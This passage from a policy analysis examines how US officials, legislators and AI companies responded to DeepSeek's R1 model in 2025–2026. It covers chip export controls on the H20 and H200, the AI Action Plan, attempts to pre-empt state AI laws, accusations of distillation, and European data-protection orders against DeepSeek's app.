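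In the letter, OpenAI also complains about how the model behaves, which most of the January statements did not do. It says DeepSeek's models more readily give instructions for crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and it links this to the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American property rights. That explanation implies that the remedy is to avoid Chinese models. But R1's readiness to help is equally consistent with its developer having spent little effort on refusals, which a developer of any nationality could do.

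Three of OpenAI's requests lean on the comparison with China:

- **State laws.** State legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills. OpenAI proposed that companies which cooperated voluntarily with a single federal office, a reworked version of the AI Safety Institute, should receive relief from state rules on frontier models. Otherwise, it argued, Chinese developers would gain from the burden on American ones.
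- **Copyright.** OpenAI asked the government to protect the training of models on copyrighted work as "fair use", the part of US law that allows some copying without permission. If Chinese developers could use any data and American developers could not, the letter warned, the race would effectively be over. The New York Times and several groups of authors were suing OpenAI over this practice at the time.
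- **Chinese models.** OpenAI wanted the United States to press its closest allies to ban Chinese-made equipment and models that violate privacy or create security risks. The letter does not make clear whether that would cover R1's weights as well as DeepSeek's app.

The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China* contends that technology chief executives profit from talk of an arms race because it brings public money and lighter rules, and that treating Chinese AI purely as a threat draws attention away from misuse by criminals and rogue groups. OpenAI's letter fits that description well. Its argument could still be true, but OpenAI's interest in making it means the letter is poor evidence of how dangerous DeepSeek was.

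Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, had sent its submission a week earlier, on 6 March. It expected AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. It first recommended that the government keep the AI Safety Institute and build its own capacity to test both foreign and domestic models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious. It also wrote that an American model, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made worrying progress in abilities relevant to such weapons.

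Anthropic also wanted tighter chip controls. It asked the government to restrict the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay below the American limits of October 2023. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips for initial training but good at generating text, which matters because the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1 requires generating huge numbers of trial answers. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for AI by 2027 and did not advocate a slowdown. It also proposed extending voluntary testing agreements, which would not let the government stop a release. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic treated R1 as one of several models that a government should test.

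### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Sacks wrote it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The introduction describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

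Much of the first part is about removing obstacles. The plan tells agencies to revise or repeal regulations that hinder AI, and the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden that might burden AI innovation. It also tells the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders, one of which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet tests of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That order does constrain American developers who sell to the government, but its stated purpose is to prevent political bias.

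The AI Action Plan has a section on open-weight models. It argues that start-ups can use them without depending on a supplier, that businesses with sensitive data can run them in-house, and that researchers need them for rigorous experiments. It also makes a strategic argument that open models could become global standards in some fields, so America should have leading ones "founded on American values". The plan leaves developers to decide whether to release weights, while the government helps by making computing power easier for academics and small companies to get. The section does not name DeepSeek or discuss the fact that released models cannot be recalled.

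The plan also says that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. It gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for these risks, in partnership with their developers. It calls for research into how models work internally and how to control them, since unpredictable systems are hard to use safely in defence. It also calls for a new centre to share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, and for government cyber incident response plans to cover AI.

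The plan's section on biosecurity comes closest to a hard rule. Someone who wanted to build a pathogen might try to order the pieces from companies that synthesise DNA. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. This is one of the few measures in the plan suited to open-weight models. It works even if the attacker has used a modified copy of R1 on a private computer, because the screening happens at a step the attacker must take outside the computer.

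Judged by whom its measures constrain, the plan is mixed but leans clearly towards loosening. Its safety measures bind federal agencies and the customers of DNA suppliers, and offer AI companies cooperation. The plan does not require American developers to test frontier models before release or to delay models that fail. The table compares the plan with what the two companies had asked for.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Action Plan |
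|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Federal relief for companies that cooperate | No request for a ban | Steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules |
| Training on copyrighted work | Protect as fair use | Not a recommendation | No policy |
| Chinese models | Bans in allied countries | Government tests of foreign and domestic models | Tests for censorship, Communist Party talking points and hidden vulnerabilities |
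| American models | Voluntary partnership with one federal office | Stronger government testing for security risks | Evaluation in partnership with developers |
| Chip exports | Wider sales to democratic countries | Tighter limits, including on the H20 | Better enforcement, with more exports to allies |

Trump addressed copyright himself when he presented the plan, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book a model learned from, and that China did not do so. The plan included some of what both OpenAI and Anthropic had requested, but the China argument helped OpenAI's requests on rules and data more than Anthropic's on testing. The plan treats Chinese models differently from American ones in only one row of the table, the one that covers political content.

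### The attempt to bar state AI laws

The United States had no general federal AI statute, so state laws were the most likely source of binding duties for American developers. In September 2025, for instance, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A federal ban on such laws without a replacement would loosen the constraints on American companies more than anything in the action plan.

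House Republicans put a ban into that summer's large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband, partly because Senate rules limit this kind of bill to budgetary matters. Supporters argued that companies could not keep up with China while obeying up to 50 different sets of rules.

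Opponents pointed to laws that voters already had or wanted, and seldom had to dispute that China was a serious competitor. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who did not want to lose the power to protect their own residents. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned about children online and about her state's musicians, whose voices Tennessee had protected against unauthorised imitation. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, with exceptions for such laws, then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support.

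In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, and other supporters presumably saw no point in defending a ban that was going to lose. A vote on the compromise a few days earlier would surely have been much closer. Even so, Republicans could not stay united behind the ban, although they agreed in principle with the argument about competition with China and the White House and much of the technology industry backed it. Concerns about everyday harms, such as fake voices and risks to children, did more to defeat the ban than concerns about catastrophic misuse of models like R1.

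The action plan, released three weeks later, was softer. It proposed steering money away from states with burdensome AI rules, but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. The effort to override the states soon resumed. In November Trump warned on social media that China would easily catch up in AI unless the United States had one federal standard. Republican leaders tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill and failed again.

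On 11 December 2025 Trump bypassed Congress with the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It says that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that excessive state regulation hinders it from winning. The order sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and tells the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous. States with listed laws can lose access to some broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these measures serve to pressure states, and the courts decide whether a challenge succeeds. The order also asked for a draft federal law that would leave states free to legislate on child safety and some other subjects, which suggests that the White House had learned from its setback in July.

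The administration released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. House Republican leaders promised the same day to implement it to "beat China in the global AI race", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). They also offered to work with Democrats, according to Salcedo's *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy* (2026), published by Bloomberg Government, which described Congress as sceptical. The argument about competition with China had by then lasted more than a year, although newer models had long overtaken R1.

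### What R1 changed

Most of the programme predated the shock, including the repeal of Biden's order and the instruction to write an action plan, which the law firm Mintz (2025) summarised on 24 January. The slogan was already in place too. According to The Diplomat, Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement on inauguration day claiming that "America Must Win the AI War". Kratsios, who was its managing director, later co-wrote the plan.

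The idea of banning state laws also predated R1. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium on new AI rules in May 2024. In April 2025 he was one of four witnesses at a House hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", along with a specialist in responsible AI from New York University (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). The first heading in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025) is "China Has Caught Up". R1 gave him and others a much stronger way to open their argument for restraining the states.

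Estimates of the American lead shrank after R1. According to The Diplomat, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had previously thought the United States was two to three years ahead of China. Sacks put the lead at three to six months. The two men may have been measuring different things, but a policymaker who moved from Schmidt's estimate to Sacks's would have good reason to feel more urgency. A rule that delayed American companies by six months would erase the whole lead under Sacks's estimate, but only a small part of it under Schmidt's.

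Whether developers moved faster is less certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 27 January that he would bring some releases forward in response to DeepSeek, Fortune reported. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but that launch seems to have kept to its existing schedule, because Altman had said on 17 January that the model would arrive in about two weeks.

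The clearest case for R1's influence is the American turn towards open-weight models, though here too the government changed its position less than the companies did. The Biden administration had considered restricting open weights, but a Commerce Department report of July 2024 decided against it and recommended that officials monitor the risks instead. After R1, opinion could have turned for or against open weights. Lutnick complained at his hearing that Meta's open models had helped DeepSeek, which, taken literally, was a reason for American companies to stop releasing weights. Six months later the action plan called for more open American models. The main worry had shifted from rivals building on American technology to the world building on Chinese technology, plausibly because of R1's popularity.

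OpenAI's reversal is easier to date. The company had released no open-weight large language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and in that time it often cited safety as a reason for caution. On 31 January 2025, asked on Reddit whether OpenAI would release weights, Altman said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight reasoning model at the end of March and released two, called gpt-oss, on 5 August. R1 may not have been the only cause, since Meta's and Alibaba's open models had been putting pressure on closed developers for longer, but the timing and Altman's words both point to it.

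The release of gpt-oss also shows that a competitive response can include caution. OpenAI postponed the release in July for more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve with the weights. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. No federal rule required OpenAI to run that test or act on the result.

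## Chip export controls after R1

US export controls restrict which AI chips China can buy but don't limit what American companies can build. The main rules date from 2022 and 2023, well before R1. Critics took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, while supporters took it as a reason to tighten them. Over the next two years, the US government tightened the controls, relaxed them and tightened them again.

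### How the rules of 2022 and 2023 worked

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

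Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded to the rule with the H800, which had the H100's processing score but slower links. The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also added lower limits based on a chip's processing power per square millimetre, so that buyers could not replace one banned chip with several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of about 2,370 was just under the 2,400 at which the next restrictions began for a chip of its size.

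| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Free of the limits until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | Free of the limits until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Restricted until Trump opened sales in December 2025 |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but faster memory. A chip running a language model reads the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so memory speed often limits how quickly it can produce that text. The 2023 export limits did not restrict memory speed, so they hindered the initial training of large models much more than the running of finished ones.

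DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, and Nvidia has said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules. In January 2025, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that R1 had made extensive use of the H20. That does not match DeepSeek's account of its training, though DeepSeek may have used H20s to serve the model to customers. The 2023 ban on the H800 came too late to prevent R1 if that chip made it possible, but if the H20 did, the export rules still had a gap in 2025.

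### Failed controls or late controls

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Engineers with plenty of chips can use more of them to solve a problem, but DeepSeek's engineers had to get more out of each one. According to the commentary, when China eventually makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The commentary recommended that America outcompete China through domestic investment and innovation-friendly regulation. It also named the black market in chips and Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad as older weaknesses of the controls.

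V3's technical report gives the argument about scarcity some support. It describes extensive work to overlap calculation with data exchange between chips, and the H800 differed from the H100 in its slower links. But every developer gains from using chips efficiently, and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with H100s. The House committee's leaders pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the American embargo on high-end chips a major obstacle.

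The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, went further and called R1 the clearest failure yet of a policy meant to hold back China's digital economy. It argued that companies are competing for customers rather than countries running a race, so most Americans should not care whether the best model comes from Silicon Valley or Beijing. The group therefore saw R1 as neither a competition shock nor a risk signal. It also rejected the idea that R1 was a Trojan horse for the Chinese state, because anyone can modify an open model and remove its censorship. Its essay does not discuss the fact that users can also remove a model's refusals to help with weapons or crime.

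The University of Virginia brief says that outside constraints, some of them American, pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, but that the company still needed sophisticated chips and got them through gaps and lags in the rules. It recommends closing those gaps. A control can slow a company down and also make it more inventive, so evidence of invention is not enough to determine whether the control was worth having.

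Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, made the fullest case for tighter rules in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that controls take effect slowly because a company keeps the chips it bought before a ban. According to reports he cited, DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. DeepSeek had probably bought the H800s before October 2023, the H20s were still legal, and any H100s must have come from smugglers. Amodei took this mix as a sign that the controls were working, since a company free to choose would have bought only H100s.

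He also argued that smuggling could not supply enough chips for future projects. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, and while a company might hide $1 billion worth, hiding $100 billion worth would be much harder. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that R1 proved the controls useless, but it is hard to test because a supporter can explain any Chinese success by saying that the controls have not taken effect yet.

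### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Amodei denied that DeepSeek had changed the economics of AI. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year, as developers find better methods. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was roughly a year old by his reckoning and had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also judged V3 to be weaker, by about a factor of two in training cost. So the ratio of the two models' costs should be

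$$\frac{C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{V3}}} = q \, g^{\,t}$$

where $g$ is the yearly fall in cost, $t$ is the number of years between the models and $q$ adjusts for the difference in quality. With $g = 4$, $t = 1$ and $q = 2$, the expected ratio is 8. DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.576 million, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was more expensive than the trend would predict. Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

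He counted Sonnet's age from the time of writing, but DeepSeek had trained V3 a couple of months before that. Elsewhere in the essay he put the gap between the models at 7–10 months. The table repeats the calculation using that gap, then also using less favourable values for his other two assumptions. The slower trend, 1.68-fold a year, comes from a 2020 paper by his team, and he thinks progress has sped up since then.

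| Assumptions | Expected cost ratio | Sonnet's cost if V3 was on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold yearly fall, 12 months, V3 weaker by a factor of two | 8.0 | $45 million |
| Same, but 7–10 months | 4.5–6.3 | $25–35 million |
| 7–10 months, with no difference in quality | 2.2–3.2 | $13–18 million |
| 7–10 months, weaker by a factor of two, but a 1.68-fold yearly fall | 2.7–3.1 | $15–17 million |

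If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's cost was close to the trend in the second row and about half what the trend predicts in the last two. Amodei's "at best" is therefore a little too strong, and two of his inputs are private estimates by a competitor. But even the row least favourable to his argument is far from the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

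Amodei thought R1 was less of an achievement than V3. Companies had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning, so anyone with a strong base model could get large gains for little money. He expected these inexpensive gains to end as budgets grew.

Amodei argued that because training costs fall fourfold each year, American companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings and spend them on stronger models. If he is right about the trend, R1 should worry people concerned about misuse more than a lucky breakthrough would. A model of V3's ability, which cost $5.6 million to train in late 2024, would cost under $90,000 three years later, whoever trained it. Chip controls aimed at one country can do little to prevent that.

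### Whether a longer lead makes AI safer

In the essay, Amodei argues from the balance of power. If China could not buy millions of chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. If China could buy them, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised the choice, harshly but fairly, as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei also discussed how readily R1 gave out information about biological weapons, so he saw the model itself as a risk too, but he left this out of his case for chip controls.

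The safety case for controls is that if they slow a rival, the leading developer can take more care without losing first place. A developer with a rival close behind has little time to test a model or delay its release. Amodei made this argument in another essay in April 2025, where he hoped democracies could use part of their lead to learn how models work internally before building much more powerful ones.

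This only works if the rival that matters is Chinese. A developer's usable lead is its lead over the closest competitor of any nationality:

$$L = \min(L_{\text{domestic}},\, L_{\text{China}})$$

Chip controls can lengthen the American lead over China, $L_{\text{China}}$, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have often been within a few months of one another. A company that delays a release for three months may lose its customers to an American rival, however few chips DeepSeek has. If the government slows all American developers together, for instance by requiring tests before release, the lead over domestic rivals, $L_{\text{domestic}}$, no longer matters, and $L_{\text{China}}$ limits how long the tests can take. Export controls could therefore allow more time for required tests, but they cannot replace a domestic safety rule, and in 2025 the administration was removing such rules.

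A lead can also be used to move faster. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei hoped that the leader would use its AI systems to get further ahead, but a company doing that has no months to spare for caution. A lead can serve both speed and caution only if someone decides how much of it to use for each, and no export rule does this.

Critics add that controls may intensify the AI race. Because the controls restrain only China, its leaders may see them as an attempt to keep the country weak and respond by subsidising Chinese chipmakers and refusing to cooperate on safety. This risk is real but easy to exaggerate, since China had been trying to build an independent chip industry for years before the 2022 controls.

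The best safety argument for the controls is probably that if a chip shortage delays the release of a dangerous open-weight model by six months, defenders have that much longer to prepare. This argument does not depend on American restraint, but it applies equally to American open-weight models, and Meta and OpenAI face no limits on the chips they can buy.

### The first demands in January 2025

American policy changed direction several times after R1. The table gives the reasons officials and legislators offered at each step. The government gave no reason for the Entity List step, so the one in the table comes from people familiar with the matter.

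| Date | Step | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Leaders of a House committee ask for H20 controls | DeepSeek, user data, market share |
| 29 January 2025 | Hawley introduces his bill | National security, economic superiority; DeepSeek as the occasion |
| 9 April 2025 | Government requires licences for the H20 | Use in Chinese supercomputers |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce drops the diffusion rule | Innovation, diplomacy |
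| 14–15 July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | Trade, Chinese reliance on American technology |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Jobs, national security, the American lead |
| June 2026 | Reuters reports the shelved listing of DeepSeek | Fear of escalation with Beijing |
| 15 November 2026 | BIS issues its remote-access rule | Evasion of existing controls |

On 20 January, the day of R1's release, Trump ordered agencies to review the export control system. In their letter of 29 January, the House committee's leaders, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, asked for the review to include possible restrictions on the H20 and similar chips. They also wanted stricter licensing for countries such as Singapore, which accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter although most of the chips went elsewhere. Among other things, they asked for Chinese models to be kept out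 of federal procurement. They worried about Chinese systems gaining American customers and data, and did not discuss what someone might do with a copy of R1.

The same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a far more drastic bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. After 180 days, it would ban imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of AI technology to China. It would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese companies and universities, with fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for organisations. After a year, Americans would be barred from investing in or lending to Chinese companies that worked on AI and assisted the military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

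The bill's definition of AI covers almost any software that uses computation to help make decisions. TechInformed (2025) reported that the import ban would cover downloading R1, and that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is one of the few American proposals that would restrict the model weights themselves. But the restriction depends on where the developer is located, so downloading an equally capable American model would remain legal. The bill's research ban has no exception for safety work, so an American and a Chinese university could not legally study together how to stop models from helping terrorists.

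In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, Senator Hawley's office described DeepSeek as a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" that had sent technology shares down, and spoke of ensuring American economic superiority. Hawley's bill went to the Judiciary Committee with no cosponsors, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025), and has not become law.

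### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia said in its filing that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two, and that the government wanted to keep such chips out of Chinese supercomputers. The 2023 limits had not covered memory speed or link speed.

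When the US restricted chip sales to China, Nvidia estimated that it would lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). It eventually booked a charge of $4.5 billion. A Commerce Department spokesperson cited the president's directive to protect national and economic security and did not mention DeepSeek. R1 had nonetheless made the restrictions more significant, because Chinese technology companies had been ordering more of Nvidia's H20 chips to meet demand for DeepSeek's models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 probably broke the existing supercomputer rules.

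The House committee published its investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), on 16 April, a week after the government had notified Nvidia, so the report cannot have caused the restriction. The committee found that DeepSeek sent American users' data to China, manipulated answers to suit the Communist Party and had very probably copied American models. It also said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export, though H800s and H20s could have been legal when DeepSeek got them. The committee recommended wider controls, better enforcement and government action to prevent and prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. The last recommendation comes closer to treating R1 as a risk signal, but the report's four findings are all about DeepSeek and China.

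On 13 May the Commerce Department announced the end of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that the rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights. Those controls exempted open-weight models like R1, but they were the only part of the export regime designed to keep the models themselves from spreading.

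The H20 ban lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, as Kurtenbach (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said the next day that the chips were part of a deal to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, whose report appeared in Malay Mail (2025). According to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*, he also said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology.

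Lutnick's second argument is serious, since customers who can't buy American chips have a strong reason to buy Huawei's. But the US government probably wouldn't have allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets if it had seen the chip as a danger to humanity. Moolenaar objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, citing his committee's finding that H20s had been instrumental in enabling R1 (*Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025)). In August Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China. Nvidia sold few H20s anyway, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

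### H200 sales and the Entity List

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has faster memory and nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, which the government had restricted eight months earlier. Trump promised to protect national security, create jobs and keep America's lead in AI, but did not mention DeepSeek or the dangers of AI.

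Commerce's rule for these sales requires buyers to certify that the chips will not serve military purposes. In a letter of 28 January 2026, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), Moolenaar cited DeepSeek as a reason to doubt such promises. He wrote that Nvidia had given the company extensive technical support when nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor, and that the Chinese army had since adopted its models. He treated DeepSeek's capabilities as a danger only in that army's hands. He asked Lutnick to enforce the rule strictly even if that stopped H200 exports.

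Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would have allowed the US government to act against it directly. American companies may not send goods, software or technology to a listed company without a licence, which officials usually refuse. In 2025 a committee of several departments approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, June 2026), a Reuters report. The Commerce Department never published the decision. Sources told Reuters that the department's head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not directly answer questions about the delay.

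A State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in South-east Asia. Officials set aside this case against DeepSeek for the sake of trade relations. Listing the company for export restrictions would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American equipment, but would not have affected the copies of R1 that Americans had already downloaded.

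### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Brookings warned in January 2025 that a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy. The US government took almost two years to address this. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether that covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented computing time to a Chinese customer. In the meantime, South-east Asian countries became leading importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now says that the 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals.

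The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo more than 12 million points of processing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS uses the same measure for single chips, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The rule also covers a data centre that already has the chips and later takes on such a customer.

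DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which add up to about 32 million points, well over this limit. But it reports running R1's reinforcement learning on 512 H800s, which come to about 8 million points and fall under the limit. A Chinese company that already had a strong base model could therefore use rented chips to repeat that step without exceeding the limit. The rule restricts building large new models much more than adding reasoning to existing ones.

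The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent evasion, and mentions neither DeepSeek nor AI safety. It also says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The immediate pressure came from the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that he resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the authorities suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

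The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The government thus tightened restrictions on Chinese access to computing and removed what remained of its attempt to control exports of the most powerful models.

### The distillation accusations

A developer can also need fewer chips if it trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was investigating whether DeepSeek had trained its chatbot by repeatedly querying OpenAI's models. In April the House committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation and stolen from American developers. DeepSeek's main reply was a denial it gave to the referees of its R1 paper, and this denial became public in September 2025.

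The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was still targeting its models, and Anthropic said DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had run a campaign to extract Claude's abilities through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1 percent of the total. DeepSeek's answer to the referees does not cover these claims, which concern a later period, and Reuters could not reach the company for comment in June.

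The American companies hold the account records that would prove or disprove their claims, and both gain if Washington treats DeepSeek's conduct as theft. They have a stronger case that such copying breaks their terms of service, since American copyright law generally does not protect a model's output. Anthropic also warned that models built this way may lack the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a copier can ask for the answers it wants and ignore the refusals. Chip limits and an Entity List designation would not stop a customer from querying Claude under a false name, so American developers have to find and close such accounts themselves.

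## Bans on DeepSeek in government and data-protection orders

Officials spoke most openly of danger when they banned DeepSeek from government devices or ordered it to stop handling people's data. They usually worried that users' data would reach the Chinese state, and said much less about what someone could do with R1 itself.

### The app and the weights

DeepSeek's app and website send each question to the company's computers, which run the model. DeepSeek said in its early 2025 privacy policy that it collected users' questions, uploaded files, IP addresses and typing patterns, and stored them in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

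DeepSeek receives no data from people who run a downloaded copy of R1 on their own hardware, as Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains. It also receives none when another company hosts the model. Microsoft began offering R1 on its American cloud service nine days after the release, and customers who used it sent their questions to Microsoft. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that his own employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, because it stores data in China and its answers might contain propaganda. The storage concern applies only to DeepSeek's own service, but any copy of the model could produce propaganda.

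DeepSeek had also been careless with data. On 29 January 2025 the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, where anyone could read more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

### Data-protection orders in Europe

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it used its powers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, to order them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

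The GDPR lets a company send personal data outside the EU only if the data will be protected to an equivalent standard there. The EU has not recognised China as meeting this standard, so a company that sends data there must provide its own safeguards. In May 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to meet this requirement, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from Germany. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. That law required the two companies to review her report and decide what to do, but did not let her order the app's removal.

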